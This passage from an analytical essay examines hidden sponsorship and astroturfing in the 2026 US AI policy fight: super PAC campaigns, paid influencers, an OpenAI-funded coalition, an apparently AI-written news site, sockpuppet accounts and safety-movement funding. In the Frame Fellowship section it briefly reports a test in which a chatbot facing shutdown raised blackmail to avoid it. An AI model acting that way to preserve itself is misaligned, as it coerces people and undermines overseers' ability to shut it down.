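It is also unclear what these people thought they were supporting. Some ads asked them to help America "beat China" and keep jobs at home. Another said "Congress must act now", and another called for a national standard for AI. A person worried about AI could reasonably have read either of the last two as a call for stricter rules. But Build American AI had published no details of the standard it wanted, and its letter for supporters to send to legislators said "let's clear away unnecessary regulations". Other ads more plainly attacked "state-by-state AI rules".

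The list's sponsor is documented, and the dispute is over how committed the people on it are. Build American AI presented a mailing list as a body of activists, which overstates their commitment unless it has better evidence than the number of names. It could publish the share of its advocates who have written to a legislator or attended a meeting, and it could let an independent pollster question a random sample of them. Build American AI and Leading the Future did not address Transformer's questions about the campaign. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First Action, dismissed the list as "vaporware", but he works for the other side and had no special access to the names. Public First Action also describes itself flatteringly, as an opponent of "Big Tech", though its only disclosed donor when Transformer wrote was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

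The cryptocurrency industry had already shown how such a list can be useful. Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, created a nonprofit called Stand With Crypto, which gave politicians letter grades for their positions and set up local chapters. Its supporters sometimes wrote to or called their representatives, and the group made at least four lobbying visits to the Capitol. Few of the people on its list seem to have become effective organisers. Even so, Transformer argues that the group let people talk about a "crypto voter" instead of a few rich executives, and that politicians who doubted such voters existed risked seeming to dismiss their own constituents.

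Build American AI has sent candidates a questionnaire, which suggests it may also plan to grade them. If its chapters and visits to Washington follow, the comparison will become more favourable to it, because people who make the trip show a commitment that a click does not. But the number who travel would then be the right measure of the movement's size.

### Paid influencers

Build American AI has also paid influencers. Its campaign offered money to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers the business of political influencers, to promote a message about the dangers of Chinese AI. Lorenz wrote about the campaign for WIRED in May 2026. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, Lorenz reports that marketing agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. A staff member at one agency, SM4, said the aim was to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's progress as a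 threat to Americans' safety. According to Lorenz, the agency said it reported directly to Vlasto, Leading the Future's co-leader.

The link to Build American AI is documented because the agency named it as the client to someone it was trying to recruit. Whether the campaign deceived viewers depends on whether the finished videos named Build American AI.

The evidence is thinner for an earlier burst of posts. In January 2026 around a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips from America's adversaries. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* argued that the posts were coordinated and that large technology companies might have paid for them. According to Johnston's later summary in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, more than a dozen accounts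 posted almost identical attacks within 27 hours, and two of them made the same typing error. Techdirt's *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations* reported that the bill had attracted little notice before then, which makes it harder to explain the timing by a big news story.

A shared typo is good evidence that two people copied from each other or from the same text, but political allies also share talking points without being paid. Johnston suspected Influenceable, a public relations firm, but the payment and the firm's role are inferred, and the client is unknown.

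Johnston then found a similar cluster of posts against a Florida bill to regulate large data centres. These began on 22 February and again fell within 27 hours. Similar wording on two unrelated bills is better evidence of an organiser than the matching interval, because an investigator decides which posts belong to a cluster, and therefore when it starts and ends. The wording does not show who the organiser was.

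In November 2026, Model Republic published more informative evidence. *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* examined the links in the posts instead of their wording. A marketing firm that pays influencers by results needs to know whose post brought in each reader, so it gives each influencer a personal link. Clicking one of these links usually sent the reader through an address at mycreator.studio that carried a code for the influencer and the campaign, and then to the promoted article. The redirect was almost instant, so the reader probably noticed nothing.

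Philip Dowdell, who wrote the report, connected mycreator.studio to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that works with right-wing influencers. In 2022, WIRED had identified another domain the firm used, and links to that domain were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021. Many of the newer links also led to pages whose URLs listed "urban_legend" as the visitor's source. A December 2023 archived copy of the firm's web application included contract terms promising creators a fee for "conversions", such as clicks or sign-ups.

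Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with such links, most of them unrelated to AI. At least two dozen campaigns were about AI, and more than 80 influencers took part in them. Some of the articles they promoted also seem to have been paid for. One site, Trending Politics, filed four of its five promoted articles under "Sponsored". In such cases, both the influencer's recommendation and the news story may have been advertisements.

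These links are much stronger evidence than similar wording, because a volunteer who borrows a talking point doesn't need a personal tracking code. The evidence comes close to documenting Urban Legend's involvement, and the contract terms strongly suggest payment for individual posts. The firm declined to comment.

The clients are harder to identify. One post was labeled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI, which documents that connection. For the other campaigns, Dowdell relied mainly on whose interests the articles served. Several defended sales of Nvidia's chips to China, and some promoted the work of an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit with links to David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI. A common theme was that Anthropic and OpenAI were too "woke", and three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI. Given this mix of positions, the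 campaigns probably had several clients with conflicting aims, so it would be too broad to conclude that "the AI industry paid these influencers".

### The child-safety coalition

The funder of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition is on record. The dispute is over how clearly the coalition disclosed this funder to the people it was recruiting.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, had proposed competing ballot measures in California. On 9 January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that the two had agreed on one measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, so OpenAI's support for the proposal was public from the start. The measure would require AI companies to distinguish children from adults, submit to safety audits and stop chatbots from making children emotionally dependent.

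The coalition was separate. Three OpenAI lawyers formed its political committee on 8 January, the day before the announcement, and the coalition launched publicly on 17 March, according to a blog post by the software company Mysterium VPN that summarises a San Francisco Standard investigation. After opponents objected to the ballot measure, its backers turned to the state legislature, and the coalition asked child-safety groups to endorse a list of policy priorities.

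According to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, the Standard reported that the coalition did not mention OpenAI in these messages or on its website. The Standard also described the coalition as "entirely funded" by OpenAI. One nonprofit leader told the newspaper that the discovery left "a very grimy feeling", and called the organisers' emails "pretty misleading" but did not want to accuse them of outright lying. Mysterium VPN's summary mentions a disclosure in the small print of emails sent in February, so at least some recipients could have found out by reading to the end. OpenAI did not reply to Gizmodo's request for comment.

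OpenAI's funding is documented, and the recruits have described their own surprise. The small print is only a partial and weak defence against a charge of total secrecy. A person deciding whether to lend a charity's name needs to know who runs the campaign, and a company that wanted them to know would have put its name at the top.

The organisations' behaviour also shows that the omission mattered. At least two withdrew after learning about the money, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. Their opinions about child safety had presumably not changed, and the Standard found the coalition's priorities "vague but fairly uncontroversial". But they rejected an alliance with a company that the proposed law would regulate. Science-minded supporters of Philip Morris's 1990s coalition might also have withdrawn had they known who created it.

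Gizmodo suggested that OpenAI had a further motive because its chief executive, Sam Altman, also has an interest in a company that offers age verification. That might explain why OpenAI liked the bill, but it isn't evidence of who wrote the emails or why they left OpenAI out.

### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, received an email from a reporter named Michael Chen. Chen was writing about an AI bill in Tennessee for a news site called The Wire by Acutus and would conduct the interview only in writing. Calvin was suspicious and sent the email to Johnston, who could find no trace of Chen at Acutus. Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was software and that the site probably had no reporters at all.

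Acutus had opened on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles in less than four months. It promised "independent reporting" but named no editors, owners or writers. Johnston ran every article through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text. Pangram classified 69 per cent as entirely written by AI, 28 per cent as partly written by AI, and the remaining three articles as written by people.

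Any detector's verdict is weak evidence by itself, but the site's own code supported this one. The file that Acutus sent to every visitor's browser included parts of its private editing system. One form had a box for background information that "the AI" would use to write the story and another for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. A button was labeled "Generate Story Draft". A public address on the site also returned each article's editing history, which stored some corrections beside a field named "aiOriginalText".

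The editing history gives an idea of how much work people did on the articles. An automated reviewer listed problems in each draft, and someone then marked them as resolved. Half of the articles went from the first resolved problem to the last in 44 seconds or less, and publication typically followed about 10 seconds later. The reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, and Acutus published them anyway.

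Real people supplied some of the quotations. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to have shared his thoughts with a group of "independent journalists". Another article quoted podcast remarks by John Sherman, an AI safety campaigner, about people burning down data centres. It named the clients of Sherman's unrelated video business and reported that Acutus had asked them whether they planned to keep working with him. Whoever ran the site could thus put pressure on a critic's livelihood while leaving the critic with no one to complain to.

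Few people seem to have read Acutus. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to it. But its articles were free for other publishers to reprint, and the site gave AI companies' web crawlers broad permission to read it. Its operators may have hoped to influence what chatbots tell their users, though Johnston found no evidence that they succeeded.

There is weaker evidence for who ran the site than for how it worked. Patrick Hynes, the president of a Republican public relations firm called Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of the four posts on X. Acutus had quoted Hynes as an expert, and its coverage often suited Novus's clients. For instance, the site attacked the companies that manage drug benefits ten days before President Trump signed a law restricting them. Novus's listed clients include the drug manufacturers' trade association, which had lobbied for the law, and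 Targeted Victory, the firm that Moffatt co-founded before Leading the Future.

Each step of this chain is plausible, but the uncertainties multiply. Suppose a reader thinks it 90 per cent likely that Novus ran the site, 60 per cent likely that Novus was then working for Targeted Victory when Acutus covered AI, and 70 per cent likely that Targeted Victory was in turn acting for Leading the Future. The chance that the whole chain holds is

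0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.38,

or 38 per cent. These percentages are only an illustration, but they show how a reader can accept every step as more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion. Only about 15 per cent of the articles concerned AI, which also left room for many other paying clients.

Leading the Future then responded to the report in a statement that Obsolete quotes. It said that it did not use the platform and had not known of it before the article appeared, but that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", and that it had ended its work with the vendor. This admission links the group to the platform more directly than the chain through Novus does, and it is better evidence because it comes from the party with the most to lose by it.

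| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Software wrote most of Acutus's articles | The site's code and editing history, supported by a detector | Documented |
| Novus ran the site | Hynes's posts and the overlap with Novus's clients | Inferred |
| Novus worked for Targeted Victory | Novus's public client list | Documented |
| One of Leading the Future's vendors used Acutus | Leading the Future's statement | Documented |
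| Leading the Future knew what the vendor was doing | Its vendor's work suited its aims, but it denies knowing | Disputed |
| OpenAI funded Acutus | Its president's donation to Leading the Future | Inferred |

A client that pays a firm for "media" without asking what that includes can believably claim not to have known what the firm did. Entergy made the same claim in New Orleans, and investigators needed its executives' messages to test it. Nobody has yet obtained the vendor's contract with Leading the Future or even learned the vendor's name.

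### Accounts without owners

In June 2026 Lorenz and the Midas Project linked Build American AI, part of Leading the Future's network, to two anonymous X accounts that were the work of another vendor. The accounts appeared to be on opposite sides of the debate. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them.

John Doomer took the side of people worried about AI, but in alarming terms. Lorenz and Johnston described one post, published two weeks before an attack on Altman, that showed an assault rifle with the phrase "we don't call 911". In other posts, John Doomer called AI supporters "organic drone[s]", predicted disaster within a year and boasted of sending dryer lint to technology companies to clog data centres' cooling systems. People associated with the super PAC had blamed this kind of language for the attacks on Altman.

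Some of the posts read like parody, and the operator may have expected readers to get the joke. But *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, a newsletter from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, treats them as a deliberate attempt to make critics look violent. It adds that the content was spread almost exclusively by people affiliated with Leading the Future, including Vlasto, and by the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon. Sharing a post does not prove that a person knew who wrote it, but if an account's few promoters all belong to one political circle, that circle was probably its intended audience.

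Build American AI admitted within days that an "outside vendor" was behind several of the anonymous accounts, according to Transformer. The admission documents the connection, so the remaining dispute is over who approved the posts. As with Acutus, the work is attributed to a contractor rather than to the organisation itself. Two of the network's vendors had now run deceptive operations within a few months. Either could have acted alone, but the second case makes it harder to excuse the network for not checking their work.

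John Doomer is unusual among fake personas because the sponsor's side invented him to pose as an opponent. Researchers looking for staged support usually start with messages that help a suspected sponsor, so they would miss an account that embarrasses the other side. An analyst measuring extremism among AI's critics might even have included its posts in the data. Anyone who quotes an anonymous account as typical of a movement should first find out whether the movement's members know the person behind it.

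Nobody has admitted responsibility in a larger case. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* described more than 400 apparent sockpuppets that had spent a year siding with Nvidia, the chipmaker Huang led, on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They posed as day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist, among others. Dozens of them had replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former national security official who wants tighter limits on chip sales to China. When an unfavourable story about Huang appeared, six accounts defended him in nearly the same words.

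About 80 per cent of the accounts gave their location as the United States, but nearly all of these carried a warning from X that the location might be wrong. The accounts' behaviour strongly suggests that they were fake. Nvidia told the Midas Project that it had recently learned of them and had tried without success to identify the source. The same accounts also supported one side in Sudan's civil war, so whoever ran them apparently had several clients. Nvidia benefited, but so did everyone else who profits from selling chips to China.

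### OpenAI and the super PAC

Johnston's headline on the Acutus report referred to "OpenAI's super PAC", a phrase many critics also use but OpenAI rejects. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, the company said that Brockman and his wife had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity. It said that it did not direct the group's activities or "have visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for it. The post also said that groups campaigning on AI should not use astroturfing. Build American AI made its admission about the anonymous accounts a few days later.

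OpenAI acknowledges that Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, gave advice when Leading the Future was being set up. Lehane had earlier helped design the crypto industry's political campaign, in which Vlasto was the spokesman for Fairshake. Transformer reports that people in AI policy believe Lehane chose Vlasto to co-lead the new super PAC, and that neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it when asked. Lehane now says he is not involved and has told reporters that OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics".

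The most direct evidence against OpenAI's account comes from Leamer, Build American AI's director, who told a Transformer reporter by text message on 3 May that four entities funded the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Leamer later said that the "corporate funders all have a say" but that they dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto, whose super PAC funded Build American AI.

A spokesman for the super PAC Leading the Future denied that it or any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and said that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made its decisions. OpenAI denied that the company or the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it. The statement about the Brockmans can be literally true even though their money helped the group, because they gave to Leading the Future, which gave to Build American AI.

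Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. People in politics often speak this way about a company and its president, and Brockman had told WIRED that the donations served OpenAI's mission. That would explain the word "funded" without any hidden corporate payment. It explains less well why Leamer said that the *corporate* funders had a say, since an executive's personal donation is supposed to be separate from the company. Whether OpenAI funded the super PAC is therefore disputed, since two explicit denials contradict a well-placed witness.

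Leading the Future and Build American AI have changed their policies in ways that suggest OpenAI's influence but are hard to interpret. In 2025 they ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law to override state AI laws. In 2026 OpenAI came out in favour of SB 315, an Illinois safety bill, and Build American AI endorsed it shortly afterwards. Leading the Future also endorsed New York's RAISE Act, after spending millions against its sponsor, Bores. The groups may have been taking direction from OpenAI, or they may have noticed that the bills were popular or were going to pass anyway. Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders gave twice as much as the Brockmans, has long opposed such state laws, so OpenAI was at most one influence among several.

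The formal separation between OpenAI and Leading the Future may matter little in Washington. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist, wrote that congressional offices routinely describe the super PAC's positions as what "OpenAI wants", because OpenAI's executives fund it. If so, OpenAI benefits from some of the super PAC's influence while its staff can truthfully say that they don't run it. Some OpenAI employees were unhappy with the arrangement and, according to one of them, pressed Lehane about it at a tense meeting in May.

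OpenAI's denials deserve scrutiny because the company funded a child-safety coalition whose recruits did not know it was the sponsor. That does not prove that it also funded Build American AI. Build American AI's bank records would show whether OpenAI paid for it, directly or through somebody else. To learn whether the company had "a say", an investigator would also need the messages that OpenAI's executives exchanged with Moffatt and Vlasto.

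## Philanthropic money in the AI debate

Defenders of the AI industry also accuse their opponents of manufacturing public sentiment. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that public distrust of AI was not organic, blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and saying that "propaganda money" from wealthy donors had reshaped the American debate. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks cited polling in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent of Americans. That gap is weak evidence that donors shaped American opinion, because the two countries differ in many ways unrelated to American philanthropy.

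The funding is better evidence. Sacks drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict AI regulation or a halt to AI development. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their funding to a few people in effective altruism, a movement that urges donors to use evidence to do the most good. They include the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. By Weiss-Blatt's count, they have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. Moskovitz's foundation, then named Open Philanthropy and now Coefficient Giving, gave by far the most. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots.

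Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic, whose founders promised to be more careful than their rivals. A sceptic can use these facts to make the serious charge that a few donors pay for warnings about AI, the warnings lead to regulation, and the regulation favours a company the donors backed.

### From research grants to YouTube

Only a minority of the billion dollars paid for publicity. AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, puts Open Philanthropy's funding for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, at $336 million. If Weiss-Blatt's total includes those grants, about a third of it went to technical work. Much of the rest went to persuading experts and officials. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, an April 2026 Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a decade in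 which donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously. Campaigning to the general public is a recent change of strategy.

Some critics believe the older spending shaped public opinion anyway, through the press. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a loop in which safety organisations publicise alarming test results, philanthropists subsidise the journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear increases demand for testing. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* identifies the subsidy as the Tarbell fellowship, which gets a significant part of its money from Coefficient Giving and has placed reporters at NBC News, Bloomberg, the Guardian and other outlets.

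Both publications are hostile to the safety movement, but they raise a fair question about disclosure. Readers of an article on AI risk would want to know whether a foundation with a strong view on the subject had helped pay the reporter. An outlet that left this out would be concealing a sponsor. To show that the money changed the coverage, a critic would have to compare the fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same beat.

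### Paying for an audience

The newer spending goes to people with large followings. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* funds YouTube series, TikTok accounts, newsletters and podcasts about AI risk, preferably by creators who will cover the subject regularly. In September 2026 it gave priority to projects about the industry's "race-to-replace" people, harmful incidents, and the possible loss of control of advanced AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the institute planned to spend $100,000 a month and had funded 30 projects by April.

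Such deals brought ControlAI, a British nonprofit, far more views than its own YouTube channel did. The channel's videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million, together more than 400 times the channel's total. One of its collaborations was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

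The Frame Fellowship trained about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60 per cent of what they published in that time to be about AI's effects on society. At its closing event in Berkeley, one speaker, Drew Spartz, described a video about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the option of blackmailing someone to prevent it. The video did poorly until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper. It then drew 10 million views.

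The Future of Life Institute also bought conventional advertising. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced a budget of up to $8 million for a campaign named Protect What's Human, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. North Carolina's share was $1.2 million. Cardinal & Pine (2026) summarised the message there as a warning that AI would soon save people so much effort that it made them irrelevant. In one advertisement, quoted in *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026), a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers, coaches and first dates "that shaped us".

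That narration is about growing up and human company, although the institute's stated concerns include extinction. A more careful criticism than Sacks's centres on this difference.

### Messages chosen by survey

In March 2026 the computer scientist Andrew Ng, founder of the online education company DeepLearning.AI, attacked what he called the "anti-AI coalition" in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026). He respects people who sincerely fear extinction but deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations "surveying the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI", and cites a large study in which a British group tested alarming messages on the public. In that study, warnings of extinction largely failed. Warnings about AI in warfare and damage to the environment worked better, and warnings about job losses and harm to children also moved people to act.

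Nearly every professional campaign tests its messages, and testing alone is not deceptive. A campaign becomes dishonest when it uses an argument it doesn't believe or hides what it wants. A campaigner who fears extinction can also sincerely worry about children and chatbots. But if a parent signs a petition about chatbots and the organiser cites the signature as support for halting the development of superintelligent AI, the organiser has overstated what the parent agreed to. Ng proposes asking whether a group's position stays consistent or changes with whatever is persuasive at the moment. This is a sensible test, and it would apply equally well to the industry's messages about China.

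The study that worries Ng also weakens Sacks's explanation. Donors had spent years and a great deal of money promoting the idea that AI could end humanity, yet the public remained largely unmoved. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, likewise found that people ranked existential risk lowest among their worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. If donors had manufactured the public's fear, one would expect existential risk to rank higher.

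Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made this argument to Roytburg in 2025, saying that people were worried about cheating, bias and jobs. The argument is a little weaker now, because safety groups also pay for material on jobs and relationships. But Sacks was already complaining of widespread distrust three months before the institute's advertisements began, so the advertisements cannot have caused that distrust.

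A weaker version of the charge is still plausible. Donors may be finding worries that people already have, making them more prominent and attaching them to a policy the donors want. Because the institute chose five states for its advertisements, pollsters could measure this by comparing opinion in those states before and after February 2026 with opinion in similar states where the advertisements did not run.

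### Anthropic and Public First Action

The largest sums for public campaigning on this side passed through Public First Action, the advocacy nonprofit that Anthropic supports. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported at the end of June that $20 million of the total had arrived in the previous ten days, and that Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million in February. On 21 July Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of the same size. If nobody else gave in those three weeks, the company had then supplied about 40 per cent of the money:

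$40 million ÷ ($80 million + $20 million) = 0.40.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours regulation, according to Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026).

Anthropic says that neither of its gifts can go towards electing a candidate, but Public First Action does take part in elections. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that its Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support Alex Bores. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported in October that it had given another $3 million to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, a Californian politician who has long worked on AI safety. Anthropic can help with this without breaking its restriction, because each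 dollar it gives for public education frees another donor's dollar for candidates. Campaign Legal Center lists Anthropic with OpenAI among a small group of donors with a clear interest in how governments regulate AI.

Only part of this money is philanthropic. Anthropic sells AI, and its critics argue that strict rules would hurt its competitors more than Anthropic. The company replies that it wants governments to be able to check every developer's safety claims, including its own, and to delay or block dangerous models. Either way, voters have reason to discount its support for such rules, just as they would a competitor's opposition.

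### What the audience knew

Safety groups have disclosed much of their sponsorship. The Future of Life Institute requires the creators it funds to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". The institute announced Protect What's Human under its own name, and ControlAI discussed its video deals with the Washington Post. Creators may not follow the institute's disclosure rule, but with only 30 projects, anyone who had the list could check them by hand.

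Some creators also say that sponsors have not bought their opinions. Hank Green, SciShow's host, told the Post that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", and pointed to unsponsored interviews with critics of the industry's hype. Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow, mostly posts about AI and work. The fellowship's 60 per cent rule set a subject but not a position. Even so, a sponsor that chooses the subject can influence what viewers think is important. Given Green's doubts, some viewers may also have mistaken a paid episode for his own view.

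Public First Action discloses less. Anthropic announced its gifts, but about $60 million of what the group had raised by June came from other donors, whom it generally does not have to name. The same secrecy protects Build American AI's donors and should be criticized equally in both cases.

Three other cases come closer to astroturfing, though none is proven. The Chinese commentary *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is manufacturing AI anxiety for us", Huxiu, 2026) describes how a public relations firm, People First, recruited creators for Protect What's Human. The firm wanted builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans, and set no minimum follower count. Participants worked within a common framework, revised their drafts and received payment 10 to 15 working days later. This resembles Entergy's search for a "single mother of three" to speak for its power plant, because in both cases the organiser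 chose the roles before it had the people. The participants are real and may well believe what they say. Whether the campaign deceived anyone depends on whether each video named the institute as its sponsor.

Huxiu also reports that an agency offered Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a popular YouTube channel, a large fee for a video saying that AI would destroy humanity. The agency supplied the script and the papers to cite, and told her to show fear on camera, but refused to name its client. Hossenfelder declined and described the approach in a video on 5 September 2026. No audience saw the sponsored version, so the offer is evidence only of an attempt at hidden sponsorship. The message suits the safety movement, but the "John Doomer" account shows that alarming messages can also come from the movement's opponents.

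The third case involves posts that people saw. Three of the articles that influencers promoted through Urban Legend's tracking links took a cautious view of AI, and Model Republic found that most posts in those campaigns showed no sign of sponsorship. So some readers probably saw paid, unlabelled warnings about AI. The client is unknown here too.

| Activity | Who paid | Did the audience know? |
|---|---|---|
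| Grants to established creators | Future of Life Institute | Its rules require disclosure |
| Protect What's Human advertising | Future of Life Institute | The institute announced the campaign as its own |
| Public First Action's campaigns | Anthropic and others | Only in part |
| Offer to Hossenfelder | Unknown | She refused, so nobody saw the video |
| Cautious articles promoted through Urban Legend | Unknown | Probably not |

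These charges concern hidden funding and the use of other people's audiences. The people involved are real, but there is some risk that their commitment is overstated. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, advertised a job paying $120,000 to $160,000 a year, with duties that included recruiting creators and video editors to "build the amplifier network". Viewers who think the members of such a network are independent will overestimate how many people share their opinion.

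Protest groups appear to have received little of the donors' money. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal for funds, PauseAI calls movement-building "badly neglected". A commenter asked what the group was telling volunteers, since it had money only until October. Fundraisers have a reason to say they are short of money, but Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also argues that the movement issued its warnings before it had built a broad coalition. Weiss-Blatt is therefore largely right that the movement's institutions grew from the top down, but this does not show that donors created the public's unease, most of which is among people outside those institutions.

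### OpenAI's search for hidden sponsors

Several small nonprofits objected to OpenAI's restructuring, which was meant to give its for-profit business a larger role. In 2025 OpenAI tried to find out who was behind its critics by sending subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to groups including Encode and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* summarises a San Francisco Standard report on the dispute.

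OpenAI's lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said the company wanted "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and to know whether their backers held shares in its competitors. The groups denied any ties to Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, or to Meta. Nathan Calvin of Encode said OpenAI seemed unable to believe that the group's staff "just, like, actually care about this".

O'Leary's question was legitimate. A competitor that secretly paid for a nonprofit's campaign would be a hidden sponsor, and compulsory disclosure exposed the tobacco companies and Entergy. But in New Orleans a public regulator ordered the investigation. Here, the demands came from the company being criticized, which was far richer than the groups that had to answer. Even a group with nothing to hide must pay lawyers and may have to hand over private correspondence, which could discourage others from speaking.

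Such a search can easily go wrong. CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company named Tesla Place, LLC, and OpenAI suspected a connection to Musk, who runs Tesla. The owners, an elderly couple, told the Standard that they had named the company after the street, which used to be Tesla Street, and that Musk knew nothing about it.

The name "Tesla" was poor evidence of Musk's involvement even before anyone asked. A matching name is informative only if it is much more likely when the suspicion is true than when it is false. Somebody using a shell company to hide Musk's involvement would avoid the word "Tesla", so the name was hardly more likely with Musk involved than without. Streets and businesses unconnected with the carmaker are also named after the inventor Nikola Tesla. As with the forged coal letters, contacting the people concerned settled the matter.

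The mistake shows that this clue was worthless, but not that every group's funding was independent. Testing the denials would require the groups' donor records, ideally with a court or neutral reviewer keeping unrelated names confidential.

### A resignation in September

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt."

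The posts drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many*, compares that with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Musk replied "Seems like a setup" to a post questioning how briefly Coxon had worked at Anthropic. He later called the affair a "psyop" (psychological operation) and argued that a new account with almost no original posts should not have been able to reach so many people. Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, was also suspicious of the wording and the speed of the press coverage.

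According to Huxiu, Coxon told CNN that he had worked on the text with a few friends in a shared document and had asked people in advance to help share it. These facts fit an organised announcement, and nobody has produced evidence that anyone secretly paid for it. Coxon is a real person who used his own name. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that he left two months before his stock options would have vested, giving up a possible fortune. That is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though not that he was right.

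Two of Coxon's colleagues, who had more to lose than strangers on the internet, then supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Musk was right that the audience was out of proportion to the account, but a conspiracy isn't needed to explain it. Lichtenberg points to growing anger about data centres, which had prepared the public for bad news about AI. He also describes an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A small, arbitrary advantage at the start can set one off. Coxon's friends may have supplied that advantage, but they could not have arranged 100 million views. A cascade can spread a true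 warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether the warning is correct or how many people agree with it.

### Ten thousand posts

Within days, supporters of AI safety made the same accusation about the response. Many accounts on X had begun attacking the safety movement as a cult, a left-wing project or a cover for large companies, and President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Johnston (2026) argued in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and their political allies were responsible for much of the response.

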